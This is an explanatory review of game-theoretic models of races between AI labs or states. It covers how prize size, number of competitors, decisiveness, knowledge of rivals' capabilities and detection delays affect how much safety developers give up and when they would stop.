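More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer firms than that, because each can put more into safety, and raise it when there are more. Restricting access to computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

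### How much of the race the prize explains

Gan tries to measure how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from each lab's disregard for others' losses. In the model, each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the total hazard over the whole period by enough.

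If a common rule slows all labs together, a month of delay has to cut the hazard by only 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, because the prize goes to one of the labs anyway. A lab that slows down alone also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which costs it another 2.5% a month and brings the total to 2.75%. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three labs, however, and each lab counts only its own third. This neglect of the loss to others is the hazard externality. It makes a lab demand three times as large a cut, or 8.25%. For N labs the required cut is

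N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N],

where r is the discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning it. At Gan's value for κ, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| | Required cut in hazard per month | Computing power spent on capability | Duration | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
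| Without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the externality triples the contest's effect, so removing either one also removes the extra racing they produce together. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest. If racing carries a catastrophe probability of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share is 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

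All these numbers depend on assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets κ so that the model reproduces this. The model therefore attributes to the contest any racing that the other forces don't explain, so the calculation can't show that the prize drives real labs this strongly. Below a catastrophe probability of about 11.8%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume that labs go at full speed.

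The common rule is also extreme, since it almost ends capability research. Labs still finish in 69 months because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the catastrophe probability would be 47%.

A larger prize makes the race more dangerous. The probability of disaster is 49% if the prize is a quarter of the industry's value, 75% if it is half and 81% if it is three quarters. Adding labs also increases the danger, because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the total loss and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability and face a 53% probability of disaster, while four spend the maximum of 95% and face 81%. Each new lab here brings its own computing power, unlike in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where more firms divide the same resources.

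In Gan's model, a single lab's restraint removes some of the risk because each lab is a separate source of danger. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace and its rivals change nothing, the probability of disaster falls from 75% to about 61%. The rivals respond by cutting their capability research from 50% to 35% of computing power, which lowers the probability to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm's credible commitment to safety can slow its competitors. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the prize, and if the prize is small enough, they respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

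If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow to the common rule's pace without any rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. A lab that speeds up alone gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the loss it risks causing. With full publication, its work would bring every lab's arrival forward equally, so two thirds of the benefit would go to others, and each lab would weigh benefit and danger in the same proportion as the industry does.

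In the basic model, making developers equally capable would instead eliminate safety. Gan's result differs because full publication stops a lab from turning extra effort into a private lead. A delay before publication or a secret research project would restore some of the competition. Gan does not consider that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

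## How much speed is gained by cutting safety, and what rivals can see

In the basic model, the developer with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They keep the model's capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for two developers (states, in their paper), but a higher score now only improves the odds. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first developer wins with probability

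exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 each team is equally likely to win, and as m grows the model approaches the basic model. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time at m = 2.5, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10.

### What a small advantage is worth

A tie shows most simply why decisiveness matters. If one of two tied developers cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. As in the basic model, each extra win is worth es and the cut costs ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

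s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1.

So two tied developers give up all safety only when luck plays no part. Solving the model at e = 0.8 gives these disaster risks:

| Decisiveness m | Tie | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 47% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 70% | 3% |
| No luck | 100% | 75% | 0% |

At m = 5 and above, a close race is still more dangerous than one with a wide lead, but a small lead reduces the danger much less than in the basic model. At m = 2.5, a close race is the safer one. Tied developers take full precautions, while a laggard that is 0.2 behind lowers its safety to about 0.91 because it wins less often than a tied developer would, and so suffers less often from its own carelessness.

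Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when developers don't know their rival's capability, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. For races where capabilities are public, they prove only that a race without luck is riskier than one decided entirely by luck. In their simulations of these public races, risk climbs steeply as decisiveness (m) increases, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

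Nobody has measured m for AI. *Information Hazards in AI Races* (2022), an earlier draft of the paper, suggests that m would be high if developers reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, and lower if they have to search for unknown algorithms. The published version uses the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates converged, the United States spent far more and went ahead despite safety worries. That fits the model, but the United States also entered the war around the same time, which could by itself explain the haste.

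In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager offer moderate luck as the reason leading AI labs published their capability results and still invested in safety. Low enmity would explain this just as well.

### When safer technology makes the race riskier

Decisiveness affects how much a developer gains by cutting safety, and safety research affects how much risk the developer has to accept for that gain. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can backfire, because making the most powerful version of a technology safer may lead countries to use it when they would otherwise have waited or deployed a weaker version.

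In one example, enmity is only 0.3, the leader starts one level of knowledge ahead, and the weaker version always has a 5% risk of disaster. Behaviour changes when the risk of deploying the most powerful version crosses about 17%, and again at about 20%. The last column follows from the example's other parameters.

| Risk of most powerful version | Leader | Laggard while behind | Both once tied | Disaster risk of the race |
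|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Most powerful | Most powerful | Most powerful | 17% |
| 18% | Weaker | Waits | Most powerful | 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Weaker | 4% |

Lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% therefore raises the risk of the race from 4% to 17%. Further improvements to that version do make the race safer, because both countries already use it and have nothing riskier to switch to. But even if the version's risk fell to 6%, the race would still be more dangerous than when the version's risk was 22%.

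The paper's Proposition 1 shows that this pattern holds for two tied countries if the weaker version is safe enough and moderately effective. Numerical calculations suggest that it also holds when one country is behind. The problem is less likely when enmity is high, because the countries then use the most powerful version anyway.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back safety findings until the findings reduce the risk substantially, or work on the weaker version so that countries choose it instead. To follow this advice, researchers would need to know roughly where the thresholds lie. The advice also depends on what safety research does, since faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

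### Seeing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that developers often take more risk when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether this holds depends on decisiveness. When capabilities are public, developers can see how wide the gap between them is. A wide gap reduces risk-taking because the laggard sees that cutting safety would gain it little, while a narrow gap leads both to cut safety to get ahead. When capabilities are private, a weak developer can't tell whether its rival is too far ahead to catch, so it takes risks it might have avoided had it known.

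For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only when m is above about 6. As luck becomes more important, two developers who know they are in a close race quickly become more careful, because a slight edge no longer wins it. Developers who can't see each other respond more slowly, since many of them aren't in a close race.

Even above m = 6, the difference between public and private knowledge can be small. In a race without luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5% in both cases for these values. The gap is larger when capability matters more. At μ = 2, with the same enmity, the risk is 38% with public knowledge and 30% with private knowledge.

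When μ is at least e + 1, the same formulas make public knowledge riskier in a race without luck if

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²) / (3e).

The journal article prints a cube instead of the first square, apparently by mistake. At e = 1, the printed version would require μ to be above 3, but at μ = 2 the basic model gives a risk of 42% with public knowledge and 33% with private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the American rush to launch a satellite after Sputnik as an example of a close race in public view. Both cases show a country speeding up because of what it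 believed about its rival. They are weaker evidence of how much safety it gave up, which the model is meant to predict.

Risk also rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each developer then gets less of the benefit of its own care, and the loser is often less careful than the winner. If both developers' safety counts equally and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, safety at e = 0.9 is 45% lower than when only the winner's system matters, unless developers were already taking full precautions.

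### Seeing that a rival has stopped

Developers in these models choose their safety level once, so they may know how capable a rival is but can't respond to what it does. If developers can stop partway, it also matters whether they can see a rival stop. An outside evaluator could confirm that a firm has stopped without revealing how capable the firm's models are. The firm wouldn't have to publish its findings either, which labs do in one of Gan's scenarios.

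At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote them in *Racing to Ruin*, which examines whether firms with that preference would stop. In its model, the danger lasts until both firms have stopped for good, and after that they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the hazard. Suppose it earns $100 million a month, and another month of development would permanently raise its profit by 2%. If the hazard is 1% a month, continuing gives it a 99% chance of earning $102 million a month and otherwise nothing. That averages about $101 million, so it continues. If the hazard is 3%, the average is about $99 million, so it stops.

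If both firms are still racing when the hazard is 3% and each can instantly see the other stop, they can both stop, because the first knows that the second will make the same calculation and follow. The firms therefore don't race past the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain, which is 2% here, in any equilibrium.

That point can still be very dangerous, especially if a small lead brings a large share of the market. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances, while a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 even if market shares never change. With fixed shares, the firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, and the cumulative chance of disaster by then is 22%. If shares instead follow the logistic formula above, with a decisiveness of 1, the firms may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8 and the cumulative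 chance of disaster is 78%.

The stopping rule also changes if existing systems remain dangerous after development ends, because stopping then prevents only the additional hazard that further progress would create. A high but constant hazard gives firms no reason to stop, and a higher background hazard can prolong the race because firms have less future profit to protect.

If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, the first to stop loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. When the average delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop also survive. Let profit grow at rate α with a firm's own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and let λ be a constant hazard and r the discount rate. Endless racing is then possible if the average delay is longer than

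(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1 per year, this delay is 15 years. Since a hazard of 1 brings disaster after one year of racing on average, slow detection alone does little to prevent stopping in this example. With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may race past the stopping point, but by an amount that shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

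### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

Delay causes more trouble when firms don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be an irrational type that never stops, and they measure trust by the probability that a rival is rational. With the values above and an average delay of three years, there are three zones:

- Below a probability of about 7.5%, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
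- Between about 7.5% and 24%, rational firms may either stop together at once or race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- Above about 24%, stopping first pays if the rival is otherwise likely to keep racing. Endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows, and at 50% its probability is at most about 10%.

Faster detection moves the borders between these zones. The next table shows what each option is worth to a firm, in years of current profit, when it thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The two middle columns assume that a rational rival will stop on an agreed date, and the last two assume that it will race until it sees the firm stop.

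| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, a firm does best to stop on the agreed date if it expects a rational rival to do the same. With a delay of one year, it prefers to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. A rational rival reasons the same way, so the agreement fails. Stopping first isn't yet worthwhile either, so the only remaining outcome is that both firms race indefinitely.

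With a delay of six months, a rational rival that sees one firm stop would follow soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. At this level of trust, early stopping is possible when the average delay is above about 2.3 years or below about seven months, but not in between.

Even then, the guarantee can be weak. With a six-month delay, if each firm thinks its rival has an 8% chance of being rational, Fudenberg and Koh's result allows up to a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever. That limit falls below 1% if each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational.
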